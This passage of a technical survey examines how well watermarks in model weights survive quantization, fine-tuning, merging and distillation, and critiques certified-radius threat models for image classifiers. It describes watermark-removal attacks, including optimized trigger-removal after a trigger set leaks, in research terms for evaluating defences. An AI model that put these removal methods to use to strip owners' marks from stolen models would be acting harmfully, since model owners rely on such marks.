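and the owner calls the text marked if ψ exceeds a threshold, which is 2.33 for a false-positive rate of 1%. Applied to output biases, this would be close to the test of Christ and colleagues.

The first theorem is about false positives. If a text was written independently of ξ, ψ has exactly a standard normal distribution, whoever or whatever wrote the text. This guarantee requires almost no assumptions, and a thief cannot weaken it for human writing by changing the weights. However, it is an average over the random choice of ξ. An owner who releases a model has one ξ for every text tested, and some choices of ξ will flag more than 1% of human texts and others fewer.

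The second group of results, on missed detections, gives conditions under which the test recognizes text from the marked model. These results assume that the log-odds of different texts depend linearly on the weights in question. Block and colleagues justify this as an approximation for small σ, but one of the results needs σ to be above a certain minimum, so the theory applies only if some values of σ meet both limits. In practice, Block and colleagues choose σ by experiment, and detection gets worse when σ is too large.

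These results apply only to text from a model with weights θ + ξ. If a thief then changes the weights to θ + ξ + δ, no theorem in the paper gives a distance within which the mark survives. The paper's robustness theorem concerns random edits to the text and a modified version of the test.

An owner who obtained the suspect's weights could use the removal theorem of Christ and colleagues, which is stated for any list of numbers. In Meta's Llama-2-7B, the kind of matrix that GaussMark uses has about 45 million entries, and the ratio between removal and embedding would grow from 57 to about 1,300. But the theorem again requires the original matrix to be secret, and the original Llama weights are public.

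### Compression and fine-tuning

Gloaguen and colleagues tested how well marks of this kind survive common modifications to open models. They marked Llama-2-7B, modified it, and had it write 100 passages of 200 tokens each. Besides the two Gaussian schemes, they tested marks that a model learns by distillation. The best-known distillation method starts from a watermark applied during generation, which favours a secret "green" subset of the vocabulary chosen at each step according to the preceding token. The model is then trained to favour those tokens on its own.

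The table gives the share of passages detected at a 5% false-positive rate, so the figure for an erased mark would be about 5%. With 100 passages, each figure is uncertain by up to about 10 percentage points.

| Change to the model | Bias noise | GaussMark | Distilled green lists |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98% | 99% | 99% |
| Rounding to 8 bits (INT8) | 99% | 96% | 99% |
| Rounding to 4 bits (NF4) | 99% | 97% | 98% |
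| Pruning half the weights (WANDA) | not tested | 97% | 100% |
| Fine-tuning on web text, 500 steps | 24% | 48% | 35% |
| Fine-tuning on web text, 2,500 steps | 23% | 29% | 22% |
| Fine-tuning on mathematics, 2,500 steps | 51% | 66% | 55% |

Rounding and pruning hardly affect the mark here, presumably because both are designed to preserve the network's outputs, which include the mark. This doesn't hold for every scheme. *MarkTune* (2025), which also embeds its mark in the weights, reports that at a false-positive rate of 1%, 8-bit rounding cut detection from 96% to 75% and light pruning cut it to 84%.

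Just 500 steps of fine-tuning on general web text did far more damage to the watermark. The text didn't get worse. For the bias scheme, its perplexity, a measure of how poorly another language model predicts it (lower is better), fell from 7.5 to 7.1. A thief who fine-tunes the model this way therefore avoids the loss of quality that the removal theorem is supposed to guarantee.

Gloaguen and colleagues also fine-tuned with LoRA, which here changed other weights but left the output biases alone. Detection of the bias scheme in text still fell from 98% to 94% after 500 steps and to 62% after 2,500. The secret noise was fully present in the biases, so the check on the weights would have given a perfect score, but after 2,500 steps more than a third of the passages showed no detectable trace of it. The text theorem doesn't cover this case because it assumes the thief changes only the biases.

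How much of a mark survives also depends on the text the owner tests. After fine-tuning on mathematics, the marks were weaker in mathematical writing than in general text. In *OpenStamp*, Bakshi, Rastogi and Pruthi (2026) found a similar difference after fine-tuning marked Llama-2-7B models to follow instructions, again with LoRA. At a false-positive rate of 1%, the bias scheme's detection rate was 97% on news-style text but 71% on answers to instructions. The rates were 78% and 30% for GaussMark, and 95% and 9% for distilled green lists.

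Bakshi and colleagues propose their own mark, which changes the whole matrix that turns the network's internal state into logits. It encodes 254 green lists, and the context determines which of them the model favours. They designed it partly because the bias scheme favours the same tokens everywhere, which lets an attacker work out the list from the model's output. In the instruction test, their mark scored 100% on news-style text and 70% on answers. They then simulated deliberate removal by fine-tuning with LoRA on about 60 million tokens of web text, this time including the output matrix. All four marks weakened steadily over the 2,500 steps on Llama-2-7B, but theirs remained the easiest to detect.

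They also tried replacing the output matrix with random numbers and retraining only that matrix. After 800 million tokens, the perplexity was still 352, compared with 15 for the marked model, and they conclude that this attack takes a lot of compute. A thief has little reason to try it, since starting from the marked matrix takes far less.

Some of the weakness in these tests comes from the detectors. Bakshi and colleagues compare a text's likelihood under the marked model with its likelihood under the original. When they scored the same unmodified Llama-2-7B outputs this way, detection at a false-positive rate of 0.1% rose from 74% to 92% for GaussMark and from 97% to 100% for the bias scheme. This comparison loses the formal guarantee against false accusations, because the typical score of text the marked model did not write now depends on who wrote it. The owner must also keep the original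 matrix private, since subtracting it from the published one reveals the mark.

A mark survives fine-tuning somewhat better if it is trained for longer or trained against anticipated damage. Gloaguen and colleagues distilled green lists into the small model GPT-2 with 9 billion tokens instead of the usual 40 million. After 2,500 steps of fine-tuning on web text, detection at a 5% false-positive rate was 84%, compared with 73% for the shorter training. *OpenMarkX* trains its mark to withstand a weight change estimated from text with the opposite bias. Its detection rate was 70% after 300 fine-tuning steps and 37% after 1,500, compared with 48% and 23% for the best competing mark.

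### Merging with the original model

People often combine two open models by averaging their weights, for example to get one model's skill at mathematics and another's German. If one of the two is the unmarked original, the merged model lies on the line between the marked and the original weights. The removal theorem assumes that the thief cannot find this direction. In the half-space picture with τ = ½, an equal average of the biases lies on the boundary.

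Gloaguen and colleagues merged marked and original models with SLERP, which blends weights along an arc instead of a straight line. In an equal merge, detection at a 5% false-positive rate was 93% for the bias scheme, 68% for GaussMark and 50% for distilled green lists. Part of the bias scheme's advantage comes from the SLERP formula. The original model has no output biases, so SLERP blends the noise with a list of zeros and keeps 71% of the noise at the halfway point, where a plain average would keep 50%. When the merge kept 45% of the noise, detection was 83%, and when it kept 16%, detection was 35%.

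Scharff, Gloaguen and colleagues (2026), in *Making Open-Source Text LLM Watermarks Durable Against Merging*, repeated the test on the newer Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with a stricter false-positive rate of 1%. An equal merge cut detection of GaussMark from about 89% to 34%, close to the 29% that simple dilution predicts. If ψ has a standard deviation of 1, an 89% detection rate implies an average ψ of about 3.6. Halving the secret change should halve that average to 1.8, which would leave 29% of texts above the threshold of 2.33.

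Detection of two other distilled marks fell from nearly 90% to 7% and 2%. Scharff and colleagues recovered most of this loss by simulating merges during training. At each step, they form a random blend of the current model and the original, measure how well the blend reproduces the watermark, and update the current model accordingly. With this training, detection of the same two marks after an equal merge was 88% and 87%. The method took about three times as much GPU time as ordinary distillation.

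A watermark is also easier to detect after a merge when every merged model descends from the marked one. In one test, a mathematics model and a German model were fine-tuned from the same release, which had learned a green-list watermark by distillation, and then merged equally with SLERP. With ordinary distillation, detection after the merge was 35% on English text, 22% on German and 8% on mathematics. When the distillation included simulated merges, detection was 47%, 70% and 53%.

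The new training did not protect the watermark against fine-tuning without merging. Fine-tuning on mathematics cut detection on English text from 98% to 36% with the new training, and from 99% to 35% without it. The training made the watermark more robust to moving the weights along the line to the original model, but fine-tuning moves them in other directions.

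## How far do fine-tuning and distillation move the weights, and does the watermark survive?

Fine-tuning a stolen image classifier at a common learning rate moves its weights beyond the certified distance within the first few training steps, and often to tens of times that distance by the end. The watermark often survives anyway, although only one of the owner's two checks may still detect it.

Bansal and colleagues measured how far fine-tuning and distillation moved the weights of networks carrying their noise-trained watermark, and whether the watermark survived. The simulated thief had the half of the training data that the owner had not used, and trained the copy with Adam for 50 epochs (passes through the data). In fine-tuning, the thief used the true labels. In distillation, the thief had only unlabelled images, so the stolen network labelled them and the thief trained on those labels,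 starting from the copied weights. Hard-label distillation keeps only the network's top class for each image, while soft-label distillation keeps the probabilities of all the classes.

### Distances in image classifiers

This table gives the L2 distance between the attacked CIFAR-10 network and the original.

| Attack | Learning rate | After 1 epoch | After 5 epochs | After 10 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
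| Fine-tuning | 0.0001 | 2.9 | 5.5 | 8.5 |
| Hard-label distillation | 0.0001 | 2.4 | 4.4 | 5.9 |
| Soft-label distillation | 0.0001 | 2.1 | 3.2 | 4.4 |
| Fine-tuning | 0.001 | 19.9 | 31.3 | 45.7 |
| Hard-label distillation | 0.001 | 19.4 | 28.0 | 38.0 |
| Soft-label distillation | 0.001 | 19.3 | 22.8 | 27.3 |

The certified radius for this network is about 1, and even the mildest attack moves the weights twice that far in its first epoch. The distances on MNIST were similar, at 1.6 to 2.7 after one epoch at the lower rate and 18 to 20 at the higher rate, but the certified radius for MNIST is only about half as large.

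The learning rate mattered more than the labels. Raising it tenfold made the distance moved in the first epoch 7 to 13 times longer across the two datasets. Replacing soft labels with true ones on CIFAR-10 increased that distance by 38% at the lower rate and 3% at the higher one. Other settings matter too. Jiang and colleagues fine-tuned a CIFAR-10 network of the same design for 50 epochs and moved it by 15.8, less than the thief's network in the table moved in one epoch at a learning rate of 0.001.

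### From a radius to a number of steps

In plain gradient descent, each step moves the weights by the learning rate r times the gradient. Suppose the gradient is never longer than L, for any batch of data and anywhere in the ball. One step then covers at most rL, and n steps cover at most nrL, because nobody can end up further from the start than the length of the path they took. To leave a ball of radius ε, the thief therefore needs

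n ≥ ε/(rL).

With a learning rate of 0.01 and gradient norms of at most 5, each step moves the weights by at most 0.05, so a thief needs at least 20 steps to move them a distance of 1.

The quantity ε/(rL) is a lower bound on the number of steps the thief needs to leave the ball, although Bansal and colleagues describe it as an upper bound. The thief may need many more steps, since steps in different directions partly cancel and gradients usually shrink as the network fits the data. If training converges inside the ball, the thief never leaves it. A lower bound is more useful to the owner than an upper bound, because it sets a minimum on the thief's effort.

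That minimum is small, however, because the thief chooses the learning rate r. Doubling r halves the minimum without adding any computation. Momentum, which carries part of each step over into the next, lowers it further. At the usual momentum setting of 0.9, a single step can be up to ten times rL. The paper treats the number of steps as a good proxy for the thief's computing budget, but the thief can reduce the number of steps needed by making each one larger.

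The formula also doesn't cover Adam, which divides each gradient by a running estimate of its typical size. Adam's first step therefore moves almost every weight by the learning rate r, however small the gradient is. For a model with d weights, that step has length r√d. ResNet-18 has eleven million weights, so the length is 0.33 at a learning rate of 0.0001 and 3.3 at 0.001.

Soft-label distillation probably moved the weights so far because Adam scales tiny gradients up into steps of the usual length. At the start, the copy already reproduces the stolen network's probabilities almost perfectly, so the gradients are tiny and plain gradient descent would hardly move the weights.

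It also means that the thief leaves the certified region sooner than Bansal and colleagues estimate. Their figure is 0.03 to 0.3 epochs, depending on the attack, the watermark and the dataset. Dividing a certified radius by the distance covered in the first epoch gives figures in this range, but that assumes the weights move at a steady rate throughout the epoch. At a learning rate of 0.001, the first step alone moves the weights more than three times as far as a certified radius of 1. If the thief's 25,000 images come in batches of 128, an epoch has 195 steps, so the thief is out after 0.005 epochs. At a learning rate of 0.0001, three or four steps in roughly the same direction are enough.

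After the first few steps, the network moves away from its starting weights much more slowly. It was only 20 away after one epoch of 195 steps, whereas 195 steps of length 3.3 in a straight line would cover about 650. Different batches pull the weights in different directions, and Adam takes shorter steps for a weight whose recent gradients differ in sign. From the second epoch on, fine-tuning at a learning rate of 0.001 added about 3 to the distance per epoch.

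### Distances in open language models

Measured distances for language models run from far below 1 to well above 100, depending on how the model was trained.

| Model | Training | L2 distance from the base model |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | LoRA, 256 steps | 0.000014 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | all weights, 256 steps | 0.0035 |
| Qwen3-4B | reinforcement learning, one task | 1.00 |
| Qwen3-4B | reinforcement learning, four tasks | 1.84 |
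| Qwen3-4B | evolution strategies, one task | 87 |
| Qwen3-4B | evolution strategies, four tasks | 173 |

The first two rows come from Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*. They wanted changes so small that users of an online service would struggle to notice them, so they used a learning rate of 0.000001 and one conversation per step. They also updated the weights in a 16-bit format, where rounding can erase a small update. A thief adapting a model to a new purpose would normally train much more aggressively. The full fine-tuning distance after 256 steps was about 270 times the distance after one step, roughly what you would expect if every step moved the weights in the same direction.

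The other four rows come from *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry* (2026), in which Hoy, Wang and Pan trained one model on four tasks in turn with each of two methods. GRPO, a common form of reinforcement learning, has the model answer each question several times and follows the gradient towards the answers that scored better. Evolution strategies use no gradient. Each step makes 30 copies of the model, adds random noise to each copy's weights, scores the copies, and moves the original weights towards the noise that scored well. On the first task, an arithmetic puzzle, both methods raised accuracy from 20.5% to about 75%, but GRPO moved the weights by 1.00 and evolution strategies moved them by 87.

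Most of the extra distance comes from random noise, which in billions of dimensions mostly moves the weights in directions that don't affect the score. These movements accumulate like a random walk. Hoy and colleagues derive a squared distance of α²dT/N for this walk, where α is the learning rate, d the number of weights, T the number of steps and N the number of noisy copies. With their settings (α = 0.00075, d of about 4 billion, N = 30), the formula gives distances of 87 after 100 steps and 173 after 400, which match the measurements.

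A model's weights can therefore keep moving after its accuracy has nearly stopped improving. In *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs*, Abdi, Gupta and colleagues (2026) trained a smaller model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, on the same kind of puzzle. Evolution strategies had nearly reached their best accuracy after about 200 steps, but the weights kept moving away from their starting values. After 500 steps, the distance was about a thousand times that of GRPO, and accuracy on an older test of common sense had dropped by about 10%.

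The GRPO figures probably understate how far a thief would move the weights, because supervised fine-tuning moves them further than reinforcement learning does. *GRRR* (2026) studied models that had gone through supervised fine-tuning and then reinforcement learning, and found that the first stage accounted for nearly all of the total change. *Sparse but Critical* (2026) applied each method separately to the same base models, and again found a substantially larger relative change in the weights after supervised fine-tuning. For a model with seven billion weights, a single Adam step that moved every weight by the full learning rate of 0.00002 would have a length of 1.7.

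LoRA usually moves the weights less than training all of them does. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a book of lessons from reinforcement learning, reports that the length of the change divided by the length of the weight vector was about 0.1% after training all the weights of a 14-billion-weight model and 0.015% after LoRA on a 32-billion-weight one. (The book prints smaller whole-model percentages, but those don't fit its figures for the separate parts of the network.) If a typical weight is around 0.02, the L2 distances would be roughly 2.5 and 0.5. The LoRA run also had half as many steps, so LoRA may not account for the whole difference.

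A radius near 1 would thus cover some light training of a language model, but not most of what a determined thief might do. Even this overstates the protection, because that radius comes from networks with eleven million weights. For Stable Diffusion, which has 860 million weights, the certified distance was about 0.015, and the one-task GRPO run moved its larger model 68 times as far.

### What survives outside the ball

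The next table gives the trigger-set accuracy Bansal and colleagues measured after 50 epochs of each attack. The ordinary watermark is the text-trigger scheme of Zhang and colleagues, trained without noise. Regularized distillation adds a penalty on the weights during the attack.

| Dataset | Attack (learning rate) | Ordinary watermark, plain check | Certified watermark, plain check | Certified watermark, smoothed check |
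|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Fine-tuning (0.0001) | 17% | 9% | 100% |
| CIFAR-10 | Fine-tuning (0.001) | 14% | 11% | 100% |
| CIFAR-10 | Hard-label distillation (0.001) | 30% | 81% | 100% |
| CIFAR-10 | Soft-label distillation (0.001) | 81% | 100% | 100% |
| CIFAR-10 | Regularized hard-label distillation (0.1) | 8% | 27% | 0% |
| MNIST | Fine-tuning (0.0001) | 45% | 59% | 100% |
| MNIST | Fine-tuning (0.001) | 50% | 55% | 100% |
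| MNIST | Hard-label distillation (0.001) | 42% | 50% | 100% |
| MNIST | Soft-label distillation (0.001) | 97% | 100% | 100% |
| MNIST | Regularized hard-label distillation (0.1) | 41% | 33% | 0% |
| CIFAR-100 | Fine-tuning (0.0001) | 19% | 23% | 100% |
| CIFAR-100 | Fine-tuning (0.001) | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| CIFAR-100 | Hard-label distillation (0.001) | 8% | 13% | 5% |
| CIFAR-100 | Soft-label distillation (0.001) | 97% | 97% | 98% |
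| CIFAR-100 | Regularized hard-label distillation (0.1) | 0% | 0% | 0% |

These scores are snapshots, and according to the paper they sometimes fluctuated a lot during an attack. Still, the smoothed score on CIFAR-10 and MNIST stayed at 100% through every attack that didn't use regularization, although the weights had moved far outside the ball. Under the plain check, the certified watermark on CIFAR-10 survived fine-tuning no better than the ordinary one. Training with noise helped more against hard-label distillation, after which 81% of the certified watermark's triggers still worked under the plain check, compared with 30% of the ordinary watermark's.

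Regularized distillation brought the smoothed score to zero on all three datasets. Bansal and colleagues suggest that the penalty pushed the weights further away. But these runs also used a learning rate of 0.1, a hundred times higher than any of the others, and at that rate the first Adam step in ResNet-18 would move the weights a distance of about 330. The experiment doesn't separate the effects of the penalty and the learning rate. The results don't include the ordinary accuracy of these copies, so it is hard to tell how much accuracy the thief lost by removing the watermark.

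The paper argues that L2 distance is a reasonable proxy for the strength of an attack, because fine-tuning moves the weights further and damages watermarks more than hard-label distillation does. MNIST is a counterexample. At a learning rate of 0.001, soft-label distillation moved the weights furthest of the three attacks (41 after ten epochs, compared with 38 for fine-tuning), yet the watermark still scored 100% on both checks after 50 epochs.

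Jiang and colleagues show more clearly how little one can tell from the distance alone about whether a watermark survives. They tested watermarks trained without noise, so they had no certificate. After fine-tuning moved a CIFAR-10 network by 15.76, the plain check still matched 61% of the labels, while independently trained networks matched at most 15%. Distillation moved the weights by 15.08, and 80% of the labels still matched. On CIFAR-100 and MNIST, fine-tuning moved the weights by about 18, and 36% and 39% of the labels still matched, compared with at most 4% and 14% for independently trained networks.

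They then gave the thief the trigger set. This thief looks for a change to the weights that increases the error on the triggers while keeping it low on 1,000 ordinary images, and shortens the change whenever it exceeds a set length. On CIFAR-10, a change of length 2 brought the matching rate almost to zero while the network kept its accuracy. Fine-tuning had moved the weights eight times as far and left the mark mostly intact.

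As with the secret noise on output biases, a weight change that is not aimed at the boundary runs mostly parallel to it. If the weight settings with too low a trigger score all lie behind a flat boundary at distance 1, a random change of length 46 in eleven million dimensions would typically move the weights only about 0.014 towards it. Fine-tuning is not random, but fine-tuning on ordinary images is unlikely to push the weights straight towards the boundary, because those images don't include the triggers. A thief who knows the triggers can direct the whole change towards the boundary.

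Fingerprints gave more mixed results. After fine-tuning, 65% of the labels still matched on CIFAR-10, but only 3% matched on CIFAR-100, no more than for the best independent network.

### Attacks that defeat one check and not the other

In a second set of CIFAR-10 experiments, Bansal and colleagues gave the thief one hour, about as long as it takes to train the network from scratch. They counted an attack as successful if it brought the trigger score below 30% and kept ordinary accuracy above 82%. These are seven of the eleven attacks they tried. If an attack brought the score below 30%, the time it took is in brackets.

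| Attack | Plain check | Smoothed check | Change in ordinary accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tune all layers | 15% (99 s) | 96% | +4.0 points |
| Fine-tune only the last layer | 62% | 0% (813 s) | +2.2 |
| Replace the last layer, then train all layers | 56% | 0% (34 s) | +1.2 |
| Replace the last layer, then train only that layer | 100% | 0% (32 s) | +0.3 |
| Train on adversarial examples | 28% (530 s) | 100% | −3.7 |
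| Laundering (the attack of Aiken and colleagues) | 55% | 82% | −2.5 |
| Round the weights | 46% | 100% | −1.8 |

Fine-tuning the whole network made the watermark undetectable to the plain check in under two minutes but barely affected the smoothed check. Replacing the last layer had the opposite effect. In both cases the stolen copy became more accurate, because the thief had training data that the owner had not used.

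A new last layer probably fails the smoothed check because its weights are tiny compared with the noise. In common software, ResNet-18's last-layer weights start no larger than about 0.04, and ordinary training probably leaves them far below the noise level of 1. Each noisy copy then has an almost random last layer and tends to put all the triggers in one arbitrary class, usually not the owner's, so the median score is zero. The layers underneath may still recognize the triggers perfectly, which would explain why the plain check works.

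If an owner uses only one check, an attack that needs little compute can therefore defeat it, even when the other check would catch the copy. None of the eleven attacks defeated both checks within the hour, so someone who has the suspect's weights should run both and treat a high score on either as evidence. Accepting either score gives an independent network two chances to be wrongly flagged, so the owner has to measure how often at least one check flags such networks and set the thresholds accordingly.

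Running both the plain and smoothed checks would still have missed some copies from the 50-epoch runs. After regularized distillation, the CIFAR-10 network scored 27% on the plain check and 0% on the smoothed one, so neither would have identified it as a copy at a 30% threshold. On CIFAR-100, fine-tuning at a learning rate of 0.001 reduced both scores to zero.

Someone who has the weights can also compare them directly with the original. If a thief retrains only the last layer, the weights in the other layers still match the owner's exactly, whatever the smoothed score is. Full fine-tuning also leaves traces, but raw L2 distance is hard to interpret. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (2025) cites an earlier finding that two related language models can be further apart than two unrelated ones.

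To get around this, the paper shuffles the order of the neurons in one model 99 times and compares the original distance with the distance after each shuffle. If the models are unrelated, the order of the neurons is arbitrary, and the original distance should be equally likely to rank anywhere among the shuffled ones. For Llama-2-7B and four models descended from it, including the programming model CodeLlama, the result was significant at the 1% level, the strongest result that 99 shuffles can give. For four independently trained models or their descendants, it was not significant. A second test, which matches individual neurons in the two models, put the probability of so close a match by chance below 10⁻³⁰⁰ for each of the descendants. Both tests work without a watermark, but a thief can defeat them by reordering the neurons, which leaves the model's output unchanged.

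## Is a ball around the original weights the right set of models to defend?

Fine-tuning moves a stolen network out of the certified ball within a few steps, so most of the copies a thief would want to use lie outside it. Bansal and colleagues accept that a thief who can move the weights only a fixed L2 distance is "not a completely realistic threat model" (a set of assumptions about what an attacker knows and can change), but still argue that the ball is the right place to start.

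### The argument for defending a subset

A thief needs a network that works, so an ideal certificate would cover every altered copy that is about as accurate as the original. Bansal and colleagues call this set the perfect threat model, a term from research on attacks against face recognition. Nobody can write the set down, because no known formula calculates accuracy on new photographs from eleven million weights, and you have to run the network to measure it.

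The defender has to use a simpler set. Bansal and colleagues call it a sufficient threat model if it lies inside the perfect set, because being in it is enough to make a network useful. They call it a necessary threat model if it contains the perfect set, because a network must be in it to be useful. The names are easy to misread, since defending a "sufficient" set is necessary for full protection but doesn't guarantee it.

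They choose a ball small enough that every network in it still works. If the watermark fails anywhere in such a ball, a useful unmarked copy exists, and robustness elsewhere can't make up for that. They cite *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), which makes the same argument about image classifiers. A classifier that can't withstand small changes to an image will almost certainly fail against a realistic attacker, though one that can may still fail. *RobustBench* (2020), a benchmark for image classifiers, likewise calls robustness to small changes necessary but not sufficient.

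For images, it makes sense to focus on small changes because a person looking at the altered picture should notice nothing. Nobody looks at a stolen network's weights this way. The thief is more like the malware author whom *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* mentions as an exception. That attacker can rewrite a malicious program as heavily as they like, as long as it still works and evades the detector.

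### Is 1.8 the largest radius worth certifying?

The argument works only if the ball contains no broken networks, because a thief gains nothing by removing the watermark from a network that no longer works. To find out how large the ball can be, Bansal and colleagues searched at each distance for the weight change that most reduces ordinary accuracy. They took 40 gradient steps that increased the CIFAR-10 network's error on 2,560 images, while keeping the weights inside the ball.

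| Distance | Lowest accuracy found |
|---|---|
| 0.2 | 85.8% |
| 0.4 | 82.5% |
| 0.6 | 80.5% |
| 0.8 | 76.2% |
| 1.0 | 67.1% |
| 1.2 | 56.1% |
| 1.4 | 32.0% |
| 1.6 | 18.4% |
| 1.8 | 8.4% |

If a useful copy is one with at least 80% accuracy, a ball of radius 0.6 meets the condition. At radius 1.8, accuracy is below the 10% that guessing would give. Bansal and colleagues conclude that the right radius lies between 0 and 1.8, and that defending a larger ball is meaningless because a network with 8% accuracy is no better than a randomly initialized one. By that standard, their certified radii, which go up to about 1, look substantial.

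The table doesn't support this conclusion, because the search found only one useless network at distance 1.8, and others at that distance could still work. Jiang and colleagues fine-tuned a network of the same design until it was 15.8 away from the original, and it classified 92% of test images correctly. A certificate of radius 5 or 20 would cover many copies that a thief would want.

The lower figure of 0.6 is also uncertain, because a 40-step search can miss the most damaging change. The real worst case at 0.6 may be below 80%. The certificate is proven, but the claim that every model within a given radius still works is based on one attack.

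At radii between 0.6 and 1.8, the ball leaves out some models that an owner needs to defend and includes others that don't need defending. At radius 1.0, for example, it leaves out the fine-tuned copies but includes a network with 67% accuracy. An owner loses nothing if the watermark check also succeeds on a broken copy like that one.

A ball around an image can be too large. If you change a photograph of a cat enough, it becomes a photograph of a dog, and a classifier that still labels it "cat" is wrong. *RobustBench* notes that critics faulted an earlier benchmark for using excessively large changes. A ball around a watermarked model's weights has this problem only when it includes networks that other people trained independently, because the certificate would then guarantee false accusations.

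Those networks are probably much further away than 1.8. Two unrelated vectors of eleven million weights, with positive and negative weights equally common, are nearly at right angles, so the distance between them is about √2 times the length of either. If a typical weight is around 0.015, each vector has a length of about 50, and the two networks are about 70 apart. By this rough estimate, the upper limit on a sensible radius is in the tens.

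Even the network with 8% accuracy may be useful to a thief, because its weights are still very close to those of a good one. At a learning rate of 0.001, the first step of Adam moves the weights by 3.3, so the distance back to the good network is short. Replacing the last layer with random weights also breaks the network at first, but in tests by Bansal and colleagues, retraining that layer produced a copy slightly more accurate than the original.

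### The shape of the useful set

The useful networks around an original therefore extend at least 16 units in one direction but less than 1.8 in another, so no ball fits the set they form. The two measurements come from different networks of the same design, but the gap between them is large.

A ball around the original weights can leave out most of the models a thief could use. Suppose that moving the weights by x in a steep direction adds x² to the network's error, and moving them by y in a shallow direction adds (y/10)². If the thief can tolerate an added error of 1, the usable weights form an ellipse that extends 1 unit from the centre in the steep direction and 10 units in the shallow one. The largest ball inside it has radius 1 and covers a tenth of its area. With one steep direction and ten shallow ones, the ball covers one ten-billionth of the volume. A real network has millions of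 directions, and many of them are probably shallow.

The same mismatch between distance and meaning occurs in images. *Is current research on adversarial robustness addressing the right problem?* (2022) points out that slightly rotating or shifting an image is almost invisible but can move it a large distance in pixel values. Removing a few important edges moves it only a small distance but can change what people see. Weights can even be changed by any distance in ways that leave the network's answers exactly the same.

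*Cert-LAS* replaces the ball with an ellipsoid that extends further in the layers that fine-tuning moves most, but still extends equally in all directions within each layer. This region more closely matches the changes a thief is likely to make. However, its size in each layer is based on how far that layer usually moves, which may have little to do with how far it can move before the model stops working.

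Another response is to define the region by behaviour. *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (2025) does this for a purpose other than watermarking. It gives an efficient way to estimate how much of weight space is taken up by a trained network's neighbourhood, meaning the nearby settings whose error on a dataset stays low, or whose output probabilities stay close to those of the original. This region is much closer than a ball to the set a thief cares about, but the owner can't learn from its size whether the watermark survives everywhere in it, and even if the mark were present in 99.99% of the region, a thief could aim for the rest.

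A definition based on behaviour must also specify what the copy should be useful for. A language model that a thief has retrained for mathematics may be worse than the original at everything else and have very different output probabilities, but still be what the thief wanted.

If "useful" means only "about as accurate as the original", the set of useful models is too large to defend. It would include the 50 networks that Jiang and colleagues trained independently on the same task. Those networks should not carry the watermark, and they matched at most 15% of the trigger labels. Bansal and colleagues avoid this problem by referring to "attacked models", so the set depends on where a network came from as well as on its weights. But a thief who trains a copy for long enough could in principle reach almost any weights. In their one-hour experiments, they limit the thief's time instead, because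 anyone with more than an hour would do better to train a new network. A limit on effort fits the thief's situation better than a limit on distance, but nobody has turned it into a certificate for these watermarks.

### A short change in the right direction

The attack by Jiang and colleagues that removed an ordinary watermark at distance 2, while the network kept its accuracy, shows what a thief can do close to the original. They assume that an insider has sold the trigger set. The thief then looks for the change δ that minimizes

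−λ × (average error on the triggers) + (average error on ordinary images), with ‖δ‖₂ ≤ R.

The first term rewards mistakes on the triggers, the second keeps the network accurate, and λ sets the balance between them. The thief takes up to 1,000 gradient steps.

Jiang and colleagues ran this attack on a watermark trained without noise and used the plain check, so the result doesn't contradict any certificate. It supports defending the ball, because the attack found a useful unmarked network very close to the original, and a certificate rules out that kind of failure. Fine-tuning left the watermark mostly intact, so anyone who had tested it only that way would have thought it much safer than it was.

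Gan, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Robust Model Watermark via Reducing Parametric Vulnerability*, compared the two kinds of movement by mapping how a watermarked network behaves as its weights move in two directions. One direction led to a copy they had fine-tuned for 40 steps, and the other was the direction in which the error on the triggers grew fastest. At each point, they recomputed the averages that the network's normalization layers use to rescale signals, which restored much of its accuracy on ordinary images. They then tested the network on both ordinary and trigger images.

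They measured distance as a fraction of the original weight vector's length. Fine-tuning had to move the weights by 0.14 of that length to make trigger-set accuracy low, but in the adversarial direction 0.03 was enough to bring it close to zero. If the weight vector has a length of about 50, these distances are 7 and 1.5, and the second is close to the 2 that Jiang and colleagues needed.

The difference between random and adversarial changes is larger for image generators. *Cert-LAS* tested SleeperMark, a watermark without a certificate, by changing the weights of Stable Diffusion either at random or adversarially, in the direction that most damaged the watermark. Random changes had no noticeable effect until their size reached 0.009, but an adversarial change of 0.0003 did significant damage.

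These sizes appear to be changes per weight, because the random direction is a plus or minus sign for each weight. They can hardly be L2 distances, since the paper's optimized attack left SleeperMark at 99.9% detection at an L2 distance of 0.2. With 860 million weights, a random change of 0.009 per weight has an L2 length of about 260. If the adversarial change was also the same size in every weight, its length was about 9. The optimized attack, which could choose how much to change each weight, cut detection to 6% at a length of only 0.6. SleeperMark therefore tolerated a random change more than 400 times as long as the optimized change that almost erased it.

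Which watermark fails first can depend on the direction of the change. In tests without noise, an optimized change of length 0.2 erased the mark *Cert-LAS* adds, while WatermarkDM mostly survived one of the same length. Fine-tuning erased WatermarkDM but left the *Cert-LAS* mark almost intact. The researchers had to design a separate attack for each mark, so the comparison at 0.2 isn't exact, but a watermark that can be erased close to the original weights can clearly still withstand fine-tuning.

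A watermark that fails somewhere inside the ball may still survive real attackers. An attacker who has an image classifier can compute which small change to an image fools it, but the change to the weights that removes a watermark depends on the trigger set or the private classifier, which the thief usually doesn't have. A failure close to the original weights matters a great deal if the owner's secret has leaked or the thief can reconstruct it, as Aiken and colleagues did with overlays, but otherwise the thief may never find it.

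### Do stronger attacks move the weights further?

Bansal and colleagues also defend L2 distance as a measure of an attack's strength, because longer training, higher learning rates and true labels tended to move the weights further and remove watermarks faster.

Their evidence compares attacks that all use ordinary training. More steps, or larger ones, usually move the weights further from the start, and they also have more chance to erase the network's response to the triggers. Damage to the watermark can therefore rise with distance even if distance doesn't cause it. Separating the two requires comparing different kinds of change, such as those in the table below. The first three rows come from Jiang and colleagues, who used the plain check on a watermark trained without noise. The last row is the noise that Bansal and colleagues add when they certify their own CIFAR-10 network, which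 has text triggers.

| Change to the weights | L2 distance | Ordinary accuracy | Trigger labels that still match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimized to remove the triggers | 2 | maintained | almost none |
| Distillation | 15.1 | 93% | 80% |
| Fine-tuning | 15.8 | 92% | 61% |
| Gaussian noise, σ = 1 | about 3,300 | – | at least 93% in about four out of five copies |

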